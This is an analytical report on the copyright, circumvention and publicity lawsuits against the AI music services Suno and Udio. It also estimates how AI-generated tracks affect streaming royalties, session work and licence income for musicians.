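Universal and Sony have asked to see Suno's agreement with Warner. Their lawyers called it "the very type of agreement" that Suno says isn't feasible, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno*. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused the request. Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case* reported that he thought the agreement's relevance was "marginal" and was concerned about discouraging settlements.

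The labels appealed to Judge Saylor. UMG and Sony's *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026) offered him the alternative of letting Suno keep the contract private but barring it from arguing that no viable market exists. That seems fair, because Suno shouldn't be able to deny that there is a market while withholding its own largest contract in it. By early December, no report had appeared that Saylor had overruled Levenson.

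According to the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* (2026), the labels have handed over the AI licences they signed, but Suno also wants internal discussions of the licensing talks that failed. It suspects these might support its claim that the labels are abusing their copyrights.

Warner's artists probably wouldn't learn much even if Universal and Sony won. Courts usually let only lawyers and experts see commercial terms like these, at least until someone relies on them at trial.

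### Did Suno and Udio break YouTube's lock?

All four cases now include a claim that the companies got around a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works, which US law separately forbids. The labels say Suno and Udio did this when they took recordings from YouTube. This claim doesn't depend on fair use in the same way as a claim of copyright infringement.

YouTube gives each video two addresses. Users see the address of the page, while the address of the media file is encrypted in a way that changes from time to time. The labels call this a "rolling cipher". A free program called YT-DLP can download the file anyway, and both AI companies admit using it but deny that this was unlawful.

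Their main argument is that the law covers locks on access, not on copying. Anyone can watch a YouTube video for free, so Suno argues that the cipher restricts only copying. The labels say that YouTube gives people access to a stream but not to the file. Saylor and Hellerstein have both let the claim proceed without deciding whether the cipher is an access control. Saylor noted that YT-DLP might reach the file by authorised means, so the answer may depend on how the program works.

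The labels argue that fair use is no defence to this claim. If they are right, they could lose the argument over training and still win damages of up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Counting one act per recording, that comes to about $151 million for the 60,202 recordings in the newer Suno case and $75 million for the 30,117 in the newer Udio case. Both sums are less than 2% of the maximum damages for copying. Suno and Udio also argue that the labels have no standing to bring the claim, partly because the cipher belongs to YouTube.

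Where the files came from could also affect the fair use ruling. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the YouTube allegations may make that defence easier to defeat. In Anthropic's case, Judge Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but ordered a trial over millions of books downloaded from pirate sites, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Sony makes a similar argument against Udio, accusing it of keeping Sony's recordings in a permanent library for later use.

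### Suno's answer and its request for a pause

Suno replied to the newer lawsuit on October 20. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno again admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube to do so. Suno says it doesn't know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings on their list. It claims fair use and also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

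Suno also pleads innocent infringement, which could reduce damages. But it conceded in 2024 that the tens of millions of songs it trained on "presumably" included some belonging to Universal or Sony, and it can't plausibly have thought otherwise. Any claim of innocence would therefore have to rest on an honest belief that the training was legal.

In the same lawsuit, Campbell reported, the labels claim that Suno found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music. The strength of that claim depends on what Suno used. If the labels mean the user preferences that Suno carried over from its older models, their claim looks weak, because those preferences contain no recorded sound. If Suno had trained v6 on songs that the old models generated, the labels would have a somewhat better argument, but most of those songs contain new sounds too. The labels would have a straightforward claim only if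 Suno had used their recordings at some stage, which it denies.

Even a weak connection between v6 and Suno's older models could help the labels when the court considers remedies. Suno retired those models in September, so it can argue that an injunction would have nothing left to stop. The labels could answer that v6 still benefits from the earlier copying.

On October 30 Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the newer case until he rules on fair use in the older one. It argued that the two cases share the same facts and defences, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), and Saylor had mentioned a pause when he suggested a separate lawsuit. That makes the request fairly likely to succeed, and the labels would lose little except time. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, had listed no decision on the pause or on fair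 use by early December.

The same day, Saylor moved the deadline for fair use motions in the older case from April to June 22, 2027. Both sides will then need time to respond, so a ruling is unlikely before the autumn of 2027. The losing side would almost certainly appeal.

### Sony's cases against Udio

Udio answered Sony's newer lawsuit on August 27. It called its training "quintessential fair use" and said that if it did infringe, it did so innocently and should pay as little as $200 per recording, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was 'quintessential fair use'*. Damages for 30,117 recordings would be about $6 million at that rate and $4.5 billion at the top rate, which is more than a company of 25 people could pay. Sony says it marks its recordings on YouTube with the copyright symbol for sound recordings, so innocent infringement will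 be difficult to prove.

In the older case, Sony is about to get evidence that the labels lacked in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that Judge Jeannette Vargas, who now has the case, ordered Udio on December 1 to produce a sample of its prompt and output logs by December 18. Sony and Udio have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative.

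A fair sample of Udio's logs will show what ordinary users ask for and receive, which the labels' targeted prompts in 2024 couldn't show. If most users ask for songs like an existing artist's, Sony will have better evidence that Udio's output competes with those artists. Udio's claim to have made something new will look much stronger if most requests are for things like birthday songs or funny songs about pets. The logs might also show how often the model produces a near-copy.

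As of early December, the next hearing had no date. A judge would normally rule on fair use, but if the facts are in serious dispute, a jury may have to settle them first.

### Musicians who are suing for themselves

The labels' lawsuits can't recover anything for music they don't own. Tony Justice, a country singer and full-time truck driver, sued both AI companies in June 2025 on behalf of independent artists. Justice's song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than eight million streams. Other musicians have since brought their own class actions:

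| Case | Rights involved | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice v. Suno (Boston) | Copyright in recordings and songs; circumvention | Three claims are going ahead |
| Independent musicians v. Udio (New York) | Copyright and circumvention | Circumvention claim survived; output claim dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Woulard v. Suno and v. Udio (Illinois) | Copyright, plus Illinois laws on biometric data and publicity | Filed October 2025; the Suno case is still open |
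| Isbell v. Suno (Boston) | Publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico; Illinois biometric law | Expanded to 20 plaintiffs in November 2026 |

Justice's proposed class, which could be very large, covers independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has been on streaming services since January 2021. Unlike Universal and Sony, Justice claims that both Suno's training and its outputs infringe copyright. The complaint gives about 100 examples of outputs resembling existing songs, but none of those songs belong to Justice or the other plaintiffs.

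Judge Saylor let the claim go ahead on August 20 anyway. He wrote that if Suno's model can copy other people's songs, it has plausibly copied the plaintiffs' songs too, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. That inference is generous, because a model is much more likely to reproduce a hit that appeared many times in its training data than a song by a little-known independent musician. In New York, Hellerstein dismissed a similar claim against Udio in May but let the musicians try again, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

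The plaintiffs own songs as well as recordings. This helps them because an output that uses the tune or words of "Last of the Cowboys" could infringe the composition even if it copies no recorded sound.

Registration may be a bigger problem. In the United States, owners normally have to register a copyright before they sue, and can get statutory damages only if they registered early enough. Record companies routinely register their recordings, but many independent musicians never do. Without statutory damages, they would have to prove how much the copying cost them, which might be a few dollars for one song in a training set of tens of millions. So even if Justice wins, many people in the proposed class could get little or nothing.

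Companies with larger catalogues are suing too. Round Hill Music, which owns and manages music rights, sued Suno in California in August and said damages could exceed $1 billion. In November, owners of rights in Elvis Presley and Eminem tracks also sued Suno, according to Engadget's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted nine music copyright cases against Suno at the start of December. Five were before one judge in California, three were before Saylor and one was in Illinois.

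### Isbell's claim over identity

Jason Isbell and David Lowery, who edits The Trichordist, filed their case in August with two other plaintiffs. They accuse Suno of exploiting artists' names, voices and recognisable styles, and of collecting their voiceprints without consent. They aren't suing for copyright infringement. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that they compared Suno to the Star Trek cyborgs who absorb everyone they meet.

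A singer who signed away her masters still has the rights to her name and voice, so she could bring a claim like Isbell's without her label. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so a fair use win for Suno against Universal and Sony wouldn't end Isbell's case. A label's licence may not protect Suno either. The plaintiffs argue that permission to use a recording doesn't include permission to use the artist's identity, and Warner has more or less conceded this by promising to let artists opt in before their voices are used.

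Sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore, joined the class action against Suno on November 24 (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno had objected that the original four plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of dead artists. The new plaintiffs largely resolve those objections. On November 25, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but only because the plaintiffs had since replaced the complaint it addressed, so Suno can file another motion.

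The plaintiffs also say that when they typed "Franz Nicolay" into v6, it produced folk-punk with an accordion, which Nicolay plays. They say "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and lyrics containing his name. Suno has long said that it doesn't allow prompts naming artists, and it now responds that current models convert a name into a general description of musical characteristics.

This is a good defence on style, because nobody owns trombone salsa, not even Colón, who helped make it popular. It is much less convincing on names, because Suno's software has to associate Colón's name with trombones before it can convert the name to the instrument. It also doesn't explain how his name got into the lyrics.

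The plaintiffs' strongest claims could be about their voices, if they can show convincing imitations. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial that used a soundalike singer, and Tom Waits later won about $2.5 million over a corn chip advertisement. In both cases, the companies deliberately imitated a famous voice to sell a product. Suno can argue that its model wasn't built to imitate anyone in particular, and that federal copyright law, which allows imitations of a recording, overrides state laws that would forbid them.

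The Illinois biometric law provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. It covers "voiceprints", which usually means data that can identify a speaker. The plaintiffs would have to show that Suno extracted such data from their recordings, and training a model on singing in general may not qualify. None of these laws would do much for session players, whose names few users type into prompts.

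### What each outcome would do to the licences

If Suno wins on fair use, it will no longer need a label's permission to train in the United States. Its deal with Warner would presumably continue until it expires, unless the deal lets Suno pay less after such a ruling. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it does. At renewal, Warner would have much less to sell, so it would have less money to share with musicians, whatever the AFM or the Music Artists Coalition had persuaded the labels to promise.

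Session players would lose more than featured artists and songwriters, because the players' best claim to AI money is that their playing trained the models. Udio would still need consent to offer a singer's voice or a remix of "Ferry at Six", so it would still have to pay the featured artists and songwriters whom fans choose by name. Suno would still face copyright claims in Europe, where the Munich court has already ruled against it.

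The judges could also split the question, as Alsup did, and find that training is fair use but taking the files from YouTube was not. Suno would then owe damages for past copying but could train future models on copies it obtained lawfully. Alsup held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If the same applied to music, 30 million tracks at a dollar each would cost $30 million, a tenth of Suno's annual subscription revenue as of February. A label could hardly charge much more than that for training alone, though it might get more for clean files, artists' cooperation and freedom from lawsuits.

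If Suno loses, Universal and Sony will be in a very strong bargaining position. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, and the maximum damages in the newer case are higher than that. But a jury could award as little as $750 per recording in an ordinary case, or about $45 million in total. The labels would have little to gain from bankrupting a company that could pay them for years, so they would probably use the ruling to get a better licence than Warner's. Warner might then want new terms too.

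If Suno loses, musicians might not receive any of the damages. Courts award copyright damages to the owners, which in these cases are the labels. Copyright law doesn't require the labels to share the money with featured artists or session players, who would still depend on existing contracts and promises. Rob Stringer, Sony Music's chairman, told investors in 2025 that Sony would share "all revenues" from AI with its artists and songwriters, whether from training or outputs. That is broader than anything Universal or Warner has promised, but he was talking about licensing, and it isn't clear that he meant to include damages. Independent artists who own and have registered their masters would benefit more directly from a ruling against Suno.

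The cases may also end without a ruling. If Suno settled at Anthropic's rate of roughly $3,000 a work, the 60,202 recordings would cost it about $181 million, less than half of the $400 million or more it raised in June. Universal's and Sony's licensing talks with Suno have reportedly stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*, but both sides will have reason to try again before the June deadline. If they agreed on a license, musicians would ask Universal and Sony the same questions about consent and payment that Warner's artists have been asking since November 2025.

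## How much income could AI music cost musicians, and could licences replace it?

AI music can cost musicians income in two ways. AI tracks on Spotify or Deezer can take royalties that would have gone to human performers, and people who would once have hired a musician can use Suno instead. Some figures on AI listening from streaming services suggest that the royalty losses are still small. Lost work is much harder to measure and could be the bigger problem, especially for session players, who so far get nothing from the licences.

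### How AI tracks dilute royalties

A streaming service normally puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides it according to plays. The lawyer Krystle Delgado told Planet Money that payments for AI and human music come from "the same pool".

Suppose a service has $40 million to pay for recordings in a month and counts 10 billion plays, so each play earns $0.004. (These figures are invented.) "Ferry at Six" gets a million plays and earns its label $4,000. AI tracks then start to get plays too, while the pool stays the same size:

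| AI tracks' share of paid plays | Left for human recordings | "Ferry at Six" earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $4,000 |
| 0.5% | $39.8 million | $3,980 |
| 3% | $38.8 million | $3,880 |
| 20% | $32 million | $3,200 |

With a 20% royalty rate, the singer would lose $4 a month in the second row and $160 in the last.

The table is based on the assumption that AI plays add to ordinary listening, which makes every play worth slightly less. If people listen to AI tracks instead of human ones, human musicians as a group lose the same amount, but the loss falls on the musicians people stopped listening to, who are more likely to be those recording piano music for sleep than stars like Taylor Swift.

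Delgado argues that there is so much AI music that it will eventually drown out human music by "simple math". But however many AI tracks there are, they take money from the royalty pool only if they are played.

### What the streaming services have found

Deezer has published the most detailed figures. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they make up more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer (2026) reported flagging about 13.4 million such tracks in 2025, which averages about 37,000 a day. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

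Fraudsters usually upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. AI helps them because it can supply enough songs that no single one needs a suspicious number of plays. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina man, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million this way.

Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. If AI tracks get 1–3% of streams and Deezer excludes 85% of those, they end up with about 0.15–0.5% of the streams it pays for. This estimate is rough because it combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a listening share from 2026, and because "up to 85%" is a maximum. Without any fraud detection, the loss would be the full 1–3%.

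Deezer identifies AI tracks with its own software, which it also sells to other companies, and the software may miss some. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so they would probably be played more on a service that recommended them. Its count covers only fully AI-generated music, so it would leave out a song with a human singer over an AI backing track, even if the backing track had replaced four string players.

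Apple Music, which uses its own detection software, has found a similar pattern. In April 2026 its vice-president, Oliver Schusser, said that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-generated but that they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Apple also excluded about two billion manipulated streams in 2025 and put the royalties back into the pool, 9to5Mac reported.

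Listeners probably avoid AI music because most AI acts are unknown and some services don't promote them. An audible difference doesn't explain it, because 97% of people in a 2025 test for Deezer couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one.

Many people have some AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people joining Deezer from other services had at least one AI track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in a survey thought they had none. But one track in a playlist of hundreds costs other musicians very little. The survey also found that 69% of people think fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, but this measures public opinion rather than income.

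### Will the losses stay small?

That depends partly on the services' rules. Spotify, which has more than 30% of the global streaming market, plans to label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations, according to The Ankler. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* that Spotify has also removed 75 million spam tracks in a year, though not all were necessarily AI-generated. In July, Deezer announced it would start deleting tracks linked to fraud and tracks nobody had played for months, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA*.

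Warner wants to go further. According to Music Business Worldwide, Kyncl told investors in August that the company had "expanded the number of deals" requiring services to identify fully AI-generated tracks and remove them from the shared royalty pool. Where such terms apply and the detection works, those tracks can't dilute anyone's royalties.

Warner therefore earns money when people make songs on Suno, and is trying to stop those songs from earning money on Spotify. This makes commercial sense for Warner and would also help its artists. It is less attractive to Suno's subscribers, some of whom pay for the right to use their songs commercially, and it gives them a reason to add a little human singing so that a track no longer counts as fully AI-generated.

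### The 2024 forecast

The best-known estimate of losses is much higher than anything the services have reported. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published it in December 2024. The *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk in 2028, a loss of €4 billion that year. It forecast that AI music would by then bring in around 20% of streaming platforms' revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for television, advertisements and online videos.

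Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* points out that "music creators" here means songwriters, so performers' losses on recordings would be additional. The study also left out losses to labels and publishers.

*AI and Music*, an earlier study for the German and French collecting societies GEMA and SACEM, reached a similar result. It estimated that 27% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or €950 million that year in the two countries. The study drew on a late 2023 survey of almost 15,000 members, expert interviews and the societies' internal data. Most members could not yet have lost much work to Suno when they were surveyed, so their answers were mainly expectations.

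Two years later, CISAC's streaming forecast looks far too high. To reach 20% by 2028, AI music's share would have to grow almost sevenfold from the top of Deezer's range, or at least fortyfold from Apple's figure. Streaming services are also making it harder for AI tracks to reach listeners and earn royalties. The forecast assumed unchanged regulation, according to Music Week's *CISAC: Generative AI could hit music creators to the tune of €10 billion*, and CISAC used it to argue for new rules.

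The major labels' results don't show any obvious damage either. Huxiu reported that Universal, Sony and Warner all increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, and that their streaming revenue returned to double-digit growth. This doesn't disprove CISAC's forecast, which compared creators' income with what they would have earned without generative AI. Their income could fall short of that level even while the industry grows.

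The labels' growth may not have helped new artists much. Older songs made up a record share of Spotify's top 50, and by August 20 no song released in 2026 had reached a billion plays there. There is no good reason to blame AI for this, but it makes the labels' strong financial results weak evidence that working musicians are doing well.

### Work that musicians don't get

CISAC's forecast for music libraries could still turn out to be about right, and streaming figures from Deezer and Apple can't be used to test it. If an advertising agency uses a Suno track instead of licensing one from a library, the library track's composer loses the fee and any broadcast royalties. The agency doesn't need to put the Suno track on a streaming service, so the loss might not affect AI's share of streaming.

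Background music is also easier to replace than a favourite singer. People who stream "Ferry at Six" usually want that song by that singer, but someone who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar for a video about kitchen tiles may not care who played it. According to Euronews, CISAC's study forecast that much of the AI music would be background music in public places and on playlists that people leave running.

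Musicians could also lose income from recording demos. A songwriter pitching a song to a star might once have hired a singer and a guitarist to record a rough version. Suno can produce one in minutes, and small flaws in the sound hardly matter because the public will never hear the demo.

The savings on a full session are large. The label paid the five players on "Ferry at Six" about $3,500, which would cover Suno's Premier plan for almost ten years. But AI doesn't always replace players. A producer might try out strings on Suno, then hire a quartet to play them properly. Cheaper demos could also make more songs worth recording.

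Tiffany Red told Planet Money that she doesn't know a good songwriter who is scared of AI taking their job. She may be right about people who write for stars, but her claim is less relevant to people who play on demos or compose for music libraries.

When a producer uses AI instead of hiring session musicians, the lost work doesn't appear in streaming figures or label accounts. Union wage records would be more useful. The Special Payments Fund already totals them each year, so a sharp fall could be an early sign of lost work. But a fall wouldn't show whether AI was responsible, because producers could already save money with sampled instruments and cheaper orchestras abroad before Suno existed. The records also leave out non-union work, which includes many demos and much library music.

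When union players lose a session, they lose the day's wages and also get less from the fund for the next five years. Based on the figures in the fund's example, the reduced payments would add about 80% to the lost wages.

### Could licence income make up for the losses?

At present, licences could probably replace the income Warner loses to AI music. The company hasn't said how much it earns from AI licences, but its streaming income gives a rough idea of how much it would need. About 45% of its $7.437 billion revenue in the year to September 2026 came from Spotify, YouTube and Apple (Boles, 2026, *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*), which is about $3.35 billion. The table below compares possible losses on this income with Suno's subscription revenue, which was running at about $300 million a year in February.

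| AI tracks' share of royalties | Warner's yearly loss | Loss as a share of Suno's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (near Apple's upper limit) | $17 million | 6% |
| 3% (top of Deezer's range, with no fraud removed) | $100 million | 33% |
| 20% (CISAC's forecast for 2028) | $670 million | 223% |

These figures are rough, partly because YouTube doesn't pay for everything out of a shared pool. Still, if Suno pays Warner even a tenth of its revenue, that would more than cover a 0.5% loss. If AI music ever took 20% of royalties, Suno would have to be several times larger for its payments to make up the loss.

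CISAC's forecast also suggests that licences couldn't replace losses on that scale. CISAC expected AI music services to earn €4 billion in 2028, the same amount it expected songwriters to lose. To cover that loss, the services would have to give songwriters all their revenue, leaving nothing for performers, labels or computing costs.

The people who lose money are often not the ones a licence pays:

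| | Streaming royalties | Paid work | AI licence income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Small loss | Saves money if it hires fewer players | Part of Suno's revenue |
| Universal and Sony | Small loss | Save money if they hire fewer players | Nothing from Suno |
| Featured artist at Warner | Small loss | Probably little change | A share that Warner hasn't specified |
| Session musician | Very small loss, through union funds | Could lose a lot | Nothing so far |
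| Library composer | Small loss | Could lose a lot | Depends on their publisher or collecting society |
| Independent artist | Small loss | Could lose session or library work | Only through a licence that covers their music, such as Believe's |

Spotify pays royalties from a shared pool, so a Suno song that earns royalties there slightly reduces what everyone else receives. Universal's artists lose income this way too, but Suno shares its revenue only with its partners, such as Warner. Even for a Warner artist, the loss is more certain than the gain, because her streaming royalties fall automatically when Spotify pays Warner less, while her AI income depends on how Warner decides to divide it.

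At a rate of 3%, the label in the earlier hypothetical example would owe session players $360,000 a year, enough to cover the wages for about 120 sessions like the one for "Ferry at Six". If AI replaced more sessions than that each year at the label, its players would be worse off as a group even with the payment. If the union divided the money in proportion to recent wages, the players who had lost the most work would get the least.

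Licence income could grow if fans start paying to remix songs by their favourite artists. Huxiu reports that AI remakes have sometimes increased plays of the originals, though these successes don't show what usually happens. Stenlund noted that no major star had publicly signed up for the new licensed models by October. Any remix income would go mainly to famous artists and their songwriters, not to people who play on demos.

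In August Kyncl compared the music industry's fear of AI to Hollywood's fear of television in the 1950s. The studios thought television would replace films, he said, but it became one of their greatest sources of profit. That is true of the studios, but actors had to fight for a share of the money. After a strike in 1960, the Screen Actors Guild won payments for actors when films made from then on were shown on television. For older films, it had to settle for a contribution to a new pension and health plan.
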